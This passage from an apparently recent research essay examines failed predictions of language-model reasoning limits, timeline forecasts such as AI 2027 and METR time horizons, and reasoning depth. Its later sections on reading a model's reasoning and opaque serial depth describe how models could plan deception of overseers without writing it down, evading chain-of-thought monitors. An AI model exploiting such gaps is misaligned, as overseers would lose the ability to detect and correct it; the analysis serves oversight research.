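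Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data. For example, 82.3 percent of one model's correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplication problems followed working with at least one error. They argued that transformers might be inherently limited at such tasks "out-of-the-box", and that telling the models to work step by step would not solve the problem. The team acknowledged that it could not afford to test much larger training runs.

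Written reasoning has raised this ceiling considerably. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 97.8 percent on a multiplication test at its highest reasoning setting and 14.2 percent at its lowest. An answer counted as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right. GPT-5 was probably working without a calculator, since one would have helped at the lowest setting too. The ZebraLogic scores showed a similar improvement on logic grids.

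The limit on single-pass answers has moved much less. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve over 90 percent of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, but that frontier models cannot solve five-digit ones this way. The paper dates from July, before Astra's release, so the limit may have moved again. Dziri and colleagues point out that all of their tasks belong to a class that transformers can express, so the theorems do not explain the limit. The obstacle must be what models learn, which training can change.

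Accuracy still falls on long problems, even with written reasoning. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight repetitive tasks, including multiplication and the list problem from *Faith and Fate*. For the list problem, they put the full method in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. All three did worse as the lists got longer.

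### Planning

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) introduced a set of planning problems, the best known of which involve the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld. The models of the time did badly on them. In early 2024, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* drew on such results to argue more generally that language models cannot plan by themselves but can suggest plans for an outside program to check.

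OpenAI released o1-preview seven months later. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested it within a week. It solved 97.8 percent of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, where GPT-4 had managed about 35 percent. It did worse when the researchers made the problems less familiar or longer:

| Problems | o1-preview |
|---|---|
| Original Blocksworld | 97.8% |
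| Renamed objects and actions | 52.8% |
| Names replaced by new random strings | 37.3% |
| 6 to 20 blocks, at least 20 steps | 23.6% |

The team classed o1 as a "large reasoning model", not an ordinary language model. The distinction is reasonable, because OpenAI had trained o1 differently. But if researchers put every model that passes a test into a new category, no result can refute the claim about the old category.

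Models soon did well on the renamed and longer problems too. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without help from the paper's planning system, averaged about 97 percent on four PlanBench problem sets, including two with disguised names. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems need at most 16 steps, so Corrêa and colleagues wrote 360 harder tasks modeled on an international planning competition, with up to 477 blocks. The models they tested had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

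| Solver | Tasks solved | With names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized four of the eight puzzle types despite the scrambled names, so memory may have helped it on those. On the four types it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total when the names were scrambled. Its lead over conventional planners is uneven. It solved 16 of 45 tasks about planetary rovers, while one planner solved 34.

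The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore false as a general statement, but two narrower claims still hold. A language model's plan is not guaranteed to work, and conventional planners are still much better at finding the shortest plan. Cost was a third objection in 2024, when *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) called o1's price steep. One hundred problems cost about $42 with o1-preview and 65 cents with GPT-4o, while a conventional planner solved each problem in about a quarter of a second on a personal computer. Conventional planners still use far less computing power.

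### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that reasoning models "collapse" on larger versions of four puzzles. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini without tools. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The models also wrote less as the puzzles approached the point of collapse, although they had tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. The researchers suggested that current approaches might be facing fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

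Critics objected that long solutions did not fit within the output limit of 64,000 tokens. This is right for the largest puzzles but does not explain the failures at eight disks. If one move takes about ten tokens, the 255 moves for eight disks take about 2,600 tokens, and the 4,095 moves for 12 disks take about 41,000. The prompt also required models to list every move of a candidate solution while thinking, so they would need to write the 12-disk list at least twice, which would exceed the limit. *The Illusion of Thinking* makes a similar reply in its revised version, which drops puzzles with more than 12 disks. It adds that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 with eight disks and within the first 100 moves with ten. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* found the same limit of about seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek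 V3.1.

A second objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river under certain rules. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that the original test included versions with no solution. The Apple team removed all versions with six or more pairs and replied that performance had mostly collapsed at three pairs, which need only 11 moves. The correction makes the test fairer but doesn't change its main result.

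The third objection was that a long answer is not necessarily a hard one. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that each Hanoi move takes little thought, and that several models could write a short program to solve the 15-disk version. The Apple team answered that such programs are probably in the training data, and that it wanted to test reasoning without tools. Both sides agree that the models knew the method but could not carry it out for hundreds of moves without a mistake.

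The "collapse" is also partly due to the choice of horizontal axis. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a small, constant risk of error per move produces a steep drop when accuracy is plotted against the number of disks.

| Disks | Moves | Success with 1 error per 100 moves | Success with 1 error per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
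| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% |

If the model made errors a tenth as often, it could complete ten times as many moves, but the point where its accuracy appears to collapse would move by only about three disks.

The constant-risk curve is not quite right, since Claude 3.7 was nearly perfect at five disks. Raju and Netrapalli propose that small errors in attention build up over the text and cause a wrong token only once their total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise level *r* and the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, accuracy on a task of length *c* is

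accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

where e is the usual mathematical constant. The table compares this with a constant risk of error when both curves pass through 50 percent at 100 steps.

| Length | Constant risk | Accumulated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

The noise curve stays flat and then drops, much as GPT-5.5's accuracy does on ProLong. In the curve's formula, halving the typical size of the errors cuts *r* to a quarter and doubles the length a model can handle at every success threshold, so the forecast doubling time does not depend on the threshold.

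The formula held for most of the 200,000 test prompts, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspected the model was switching methods as the numbers got longer, and the formula worked once they prescribed a single method. They also showed that a better prompt can reduce the noise. When they told Gemini 2.5 Flash to treat numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place, it multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

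Raju and Netrapalli gave three models the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, relabeled the disks at random, and asked for the first *c* moves of a ten-disk solution. All three models still failed when *c* was large. These results support a different explanation of the collapse, but the limit still held for models from 2025.

No one seems to have published the same test for models from late 2026. Newer models can probably list the 1,023 moves for ten disks in one reply, since GPT-5 produced a 1,729-step plan and added 2,176 numbers. The million-move solution by Meyerson and colleagues does not show whether a model can do this in one reply, because it used a separate model call for each move.

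### Which assumptions failed

| Predicted limit | Outcome by late 2026 | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| One pass solves only problems in TC⁰ | Theorem holds | None, though new designs may fall outside it |
| Correct answers become exponentially rare with length | Formula holds, practical ceiling moved | Models do not repair errors |
| Multiplication and logic grids fail beyond small sizes | Moved far with written reasoning, less without it | Training methods stay the same |
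| Language models cannot plan | Moved; no guarantees or reliably shortest plans | Training methods stay the same |
| Reasoning models collapse at about eight Hanoi disks | Stands for 2025 models in one reply, untested for newer ones | None shown to have failed |

When a practical ceiling moved, the researchers had usually measured the existing models correctly. Their mistake was treating a limit of those models as a limit of the whole approach. Developers then changed something the prediction had held fixed, most often by training models to reason at length and correct themselves. The theorems still hold because their assumptions are explicit and don't involve training.

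A forecaster who predicts that growth will stop should therefore ask which conditions cause the limit and how likely developers are to change them. A limit that depends on the training data or the length of written reasoning could disappear with the next model, but removing one that depends on a fixed number of layers would require a new architecture.

Five predictions are too few to estimate how often predicted limits turn out to be wrong, and these five became famous partly because they were bold. Their failure also does not show that growth is regular. PlanBench scores rose slowly for two years and then jumped with o1. A forecaster who rejected the ceiling in early 2024 by extending the existing trend would still have missed the jump.

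### Optimistic predictions

Optimists have also made claims that tests did not support. OpenAI presented o1 as better at recognizing problems that have no solution. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested this by adding an impossible goal to 100 Blocksworld problems. The model identified only 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. When the problems used random names, it identified 16 percent of the impossible ones but also rejected 11.5 percent of the solvable ones. On ProLong, several newer models have the opposite fault and call nearly everything unprovable, so detecting more impossible problems would not by itself be progress.

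Other optimistic predictions are too vague to check. The Decoder reports that Adam Brown, a researcher at Google DeepMind, saw no sign of saturation and expected models to keep improving with more data and computing power. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which fits this view, although some of the progress came from new training methods and large teams of agents. But Brown gave no test, rate or date, so slower progress would have fitted his prediction just as well.

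Numerical forecasts have a mixed record. METR's later estimates of how fast time horizons grow have stayed within the range it gave in 2025. Ward and colleagues' trend for single-pass answers rose too slowly to predict Astra. The *AI 2027* projection was far above the 80 percent horizons that Naam calculated for OpenAI and Google, although the two sets of figures did not measure quite the same thing.

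Trends in what models can sometimes do have held up fairly well, but optimists have tended to claim too early that models can do something dependably. Pessimists made nearly the opposite mistake by treating frequent failure as proof that a model of that kind could never succeed.

### Wording a ceiling so that it can be checked

The claim that "language models cannot plan" does not specify which models, how long the plans are or how often a model must fail. A checkable prediction needs a fixed problem generator, a problem size, a success threshold and a deadline. It must also state whether the model may use tools or several calls, and how much it may write. Without those conditions, people can fairly cite a failure at eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi as support for the claim and a million correct moves as evidence against it.

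*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. Its advantage is that anyone can disprove a claimed horizon with one wrong answer. The measure also tends to grow with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, so it can track progress. But the result depends on how many problems the researcher tries. A model that is right 99.9 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of answering 1,000 problems without a mistake. An 80 percent threshold is better for measuring a trend, though the zero-error horizon is better for showing where a model is not yet dependable.

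A checkable version of the Hanoi claim might be that no model released before 2028 will list a valid 12-disk solution in at least 80 of 100 single replies, with no tools and up to 200,000 tokens per reply. The token limit leaves room to write all 4,095 moves about four times, so failures would be hard to blame on lack of space. The prediction may well prove false, but people should be able to agree on whether it did.

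ProLong's results need the same care, because GPT-5.5's drop in accuracy by depth 20 is a result for one model working without an interpreter. It becomes a prediction about reasoning depth only if someone specifies which later models should also fail, and by when.

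## Using reasoning depth in timeline and risk forecasts

Forecasters care about reasoning depth mainly because it might help answer other questions, such as when agents will manage a month of work alone, or whether people can oversee a model by reading what it writes. Depth is better suited to the question about oversight. The best-known timeline forecasts rely on time horizons, staff surveys and combined benchmark scores, and so far depth has not proved useful enough to include with them.

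### Does depth lead?

A leading indicator changes before the outcome it is used to forecast and has a stable relationship with that outcome. To be useful, it should also be easy to measure, be well below its maximum score, and predict new results better than simpler methods do.

No one has shown that reasoning depth rises before time horizons do. Researchers test both on the same released models, so a depth score gives early warning only if the depth test finishes sooner. Depth would lead if it jumped in one generation of models and time horizons jumped in the next. GPT-6 Astra is the case to watch because its single-pass depth rose sharply in September 2026 while its reported time horizon stayed near the trend. If time horizons accelerate sharply in 2027, that would be a first hint that depth leads, though a single case could be a coincidence.

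The relation between reasoning depth and task length is also unstable. The exponent that links depth to time horizon ranges from about 0.7 to more than 9, depending on the measure and the period, so a doubling of depth could go with anything from a 1.6-fold to a 500-fold rise in time horizon.

Depth does better on cost and saturation, because a program can keep generating deeper problems, although developers can also train on them.

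Nobody seems to have tested whether forecasts based on reasoning depth are more accurate than those from simpler methods. The main alternative is to extend a straight line through past time horizons, which requires no depth data.

### *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has used time horizons more than any other measure. In that scenario, published in 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and found that progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75 percent as more data came in.

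By then the AI Futures Project had a new model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier models had. Its main coding milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Forecasters first choose the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need. The model converts this into a required amount of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and simulates when a developer will reach it.

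*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) called METR's trend the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation. In it, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the 80 percent horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. His median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

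These dates also depend on growth speeding up. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80 percent horizon of about an hour in February 2026. If a work year is 2,000 hours, a one-year horizon is 11 doublings away. At four months per doubling, it would arrive around October 2029, or in late 2031 under Kokotajlo's earlier assumptions.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how far growth will depart from a steady exponential. The group added two other methods, one using AI revenue and the other using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

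months remaining = *D* × log₂((*U*₂ − 1) / (*U*₁ − 1))

Here *D* is the doubling time in months, *U*₁ is the current uplift and *U*₂ is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide. Kokotajlo estimated *D* at 5 months, *U*₁ at 2 and *U*₂ at 20, which gives 21 months, or May 2028.

The current uplift is hard to measure. A survey of Anthropic staff gave an average of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, and the lower figure would push the date back to spring 2030. METR thinks its figures are too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

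All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method.

### The November 2026 revision

In November, the group moved its forecasts earlier again, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR found that Anthropic's internal benchmark index rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterward, 1.9 times as fast. This ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about question difficulty. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

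Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI.

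Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. To update the model, the forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. These gave a median date of February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date therefore comes from combinations of assumptions that the group had considered unlikely in August. The forecasters could not establish why the model had been wrong, and outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

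A different explanation of the speedup would weaken the forecast. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread still active in late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Since each company sped up once, Anthropic's acceleration may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later than at OpenAI, rather than from AI doing research. If so, there is less reason to expect the pace to keep increasing.

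None of the methods in these updates uses reasoning depth. Depth would also have the same main problem as time horizons, because nobody knows how deeply a model must reason to replace a software engineer.

### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50 percent time horizon that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up. The forecast's 20th to 80th percentile range was 15 to 40 hours.

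By March 5, Cotra considered this forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, so one more doubling in ten months would reach the median. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if horizons that long could still be measured.

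The choice of trend made most of the difference. The table shows a five-hour horizon in late November 2025 extrapolated to the end of 2026 at each of the three rates METR published about two weeks after Cotra's forecast.

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 21 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 42 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 115 hours |

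In September, GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon was about a work week, already at the top of Cotra's January range. One more doubling by the end of the year would give about 80 hours, between the January and March guesses. With a measure of depth, Cotra might have seen in January that growth was speeding up, but no published depth series covered enough recent models to show it.

If most very long projects are collections of shorter ones, as Cotra suspects, an agent that could do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. Forecasting that measure from depth would require predicting the longest chain of dependent work, which is closer to depth than hours of individual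 labor are.

### Combined benchmark scores

Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates that growth in the index nearly doubled in April 2024 and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent six months later. The April date is probably too early, because the first reasoning models, which probably caused much of the acceleration, came out only in September 2024.

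An index can also miss or exaggerate changes, depending on its tests. Epoch AI compared four measures, and one, based on the coding test WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 allows five attempts and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions. Depth tests without tools may also miss acceleration in agent work.

### Pretraining loss

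In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure that researchers can take before a model finishes training. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p* over text the model has not seen, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower loss means better prediction.

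OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. The change may be less dramatic than it looks, since *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Toby Ord is concerned that the acceleration is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz, who reports this concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), doubts it.

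Loss would have been a poor guide to long AI work in the preceding years. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while METR's time horizons rose from minutes to hours. The table's examples come from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the reply by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
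|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Most of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet similarly had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, since it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the number by changing how they train the model or format the test. A limit could also push them toward more reinforcement learning,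 which may be riskier. Different companies' loss figures are not comparable, although the slopes of their trends are.

Loss also differs from other measures for 2026, showing a break in the trend that does not appear in Epoch's index or the combined index that Kinniment and colleagues use. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers offered a hypothesis on December 5 to explain the gap, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This proposed difference between models resembles the difference between single-pass depth and depth with written reasoning, and testing both kinds of depth on the same models could help check the hypothesis.

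### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models write down. This works best when a problem is too deep for a single pass, because the model then has to write down intermediate results. As single-pass depth grows, a model can do more reasoning, possibly including planning to deceive its overseers, without writing it down.

Using reasoning depth for oversight avoids the hardest premises in the forecast of long work. An overseer wants to know how much sequential reasoning a model can do without writing it down. A single-pass test measures this, so the overseer doesn't need to convert steps into hours. Tools and memory are also less of a problem, because a program call or a saved note usually leaves text that a monitor can inspect.

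The success threshold should be much lower for this purpose. Astra answered only 20 percent of Subramani's six-step questions correctly without written reasoning. That would be too unreliable for most work, but a monitor that relied on six-step reasoning always appearing in writing could miss it up to one time in five. A threshold of 5 or 10 percent, corrected for guessing, would be more suitable than 50 percent. The test questions should also require reasoning similar to the kind that worries overseers, since Astra's depth varies so much between tasks.

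### Opaque serial depth

Researchers can test a model's single-pass depth only after training it, but they can calculate a limit on it beforehand from the model's design. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable step such as written reasoning. They calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models and released a program that does the same for other networks.

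The result depends on which steps count as interpretable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, counts a step if it outputs text (or other media people can understand) and the model first learned to produce that output by imitating such material. A step doesn't count if the developer adds new tokens without human meanings, repurposes tokens to carry another kind of data, or trains through them as if they were continuous internal signals. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't disqualify a step.

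Redwood then represents the model as a circuit of at most 10^26 simple operations, each combining two 32-bit values into one. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through this circuit that avoids every interpretable step. If several circuits compute the same function, the shallowest one sets the figure. For a standard transformer, the result is roughly

layers × (4⌈log₂ *w*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 17)

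where *w* is the number of values in the model's internal representation of each token, *n* is the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The logarithms come from adding numbers in pairs, as with GPT-5's long sums.

For a model with 100 layers and a width of 8,192 processing a text of 262,144 tokens, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 18 + 17 = 87 operations, for a total of 8,700. Doubling the text length adds only 100 operations and doubling the width adds 400, but doubling the number of layers adds 8,700.

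Written reasoning does not increase this figure, however long it gets, because the count starts again at each word the model writes. Text notes between agents do not increase it either, for the same reason. But if the model passes internal signals directly to its next step, the depths add up. A thousand such steps would raise the example from 8,700 to 8.7 million. Looping through the same layers twice would double the figure.

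Redwood finds that no open model with ordinary written reasoning exceeds a depth of 17,000, and would be surprised if a closed one had more than twice that. Depth has grown little in recent years, so doubling it by looping layers would match years of growth at the recent rate.

For some designs, a forecaster's estimate of reasoning depth depends on whether people can read the model's intermediate steps. Google's DiffusionGemma, for example, refines its text over several rounds instead of writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the model's opaque serial depth is up to 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model if the intermediate rounds are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if people can read them.

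Opaque serial depth is also an upper limit rather than a measure of what a model can do. It counts thousands of elementary operations, while a single inference step may take many layers. Training could improve single-pass reasoning without changing the figure. It could also make written reasoning illegible while the formula still treats it as readable. Redwood Research therefore recommends tracking opaque serial depth alongside single-pass tests.

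The two measures together could help explain a jump like Astra's. If single-pass scores rose while opaque serial depth stayed the same, the model must have learned to use its layers better. If both rose, the new architecture may be responsible, and more loops could bring further growth. Redwood notes that Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models and that greater depth could be one cause.

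### Writing a forecast that can fail

To be useful, a depth forecast must specify which results would prove it wrong. The example below is a forecast of single-pass depth because the measure is most clearly useful there.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Greatest reliable depth of any public model on new chains of fairly rare facts, written to match Subramani's in difficulty |
| Threshold | 50% correct after correcting for guesses, with at least 200 questions per depth |
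| Tools and writing | No tools, written reasoning or padding, and one model call per question |
| Starting point and deadline | Astra at five steps in September 2026, best model at the end of 2027 |
| Forecast | 12 steps, with an 80% interval from 6 to 20 |
| Refuting result | A best result of 5 or fewer steps, or of more than 20 |

The central figure is based on depth doubling every 373 days, the rate Ward and colleagues found for single-pass time horizons. The upper end allows for another fourfold jump like the one Baert measured between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. For the lower end, a model must manage at least one more step than Astra did. This interval is a judgment because too few models have been tested on chains of facts to calculate one. Researchers should first retest Astra on the new questions and adjust the forecast if the starting depth is not five. For oversight, they should publish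 a second forecast at a threshold of 10 percent.

An 80 percent interval should miss one time in five, so a single miss would refute this forecast but not the method behind it. A fair test of the method needs a series of forecasts, scored against a baseline that always predicts no change from the current best model.

Before METR tests the next ten models, anyone using reasoning depth to forecast long AI work should also publish two sets of predictions of the models' time horizons, one that uses depth and one that does not. If including depth does not reduce the average error, the forecaster should drop it.
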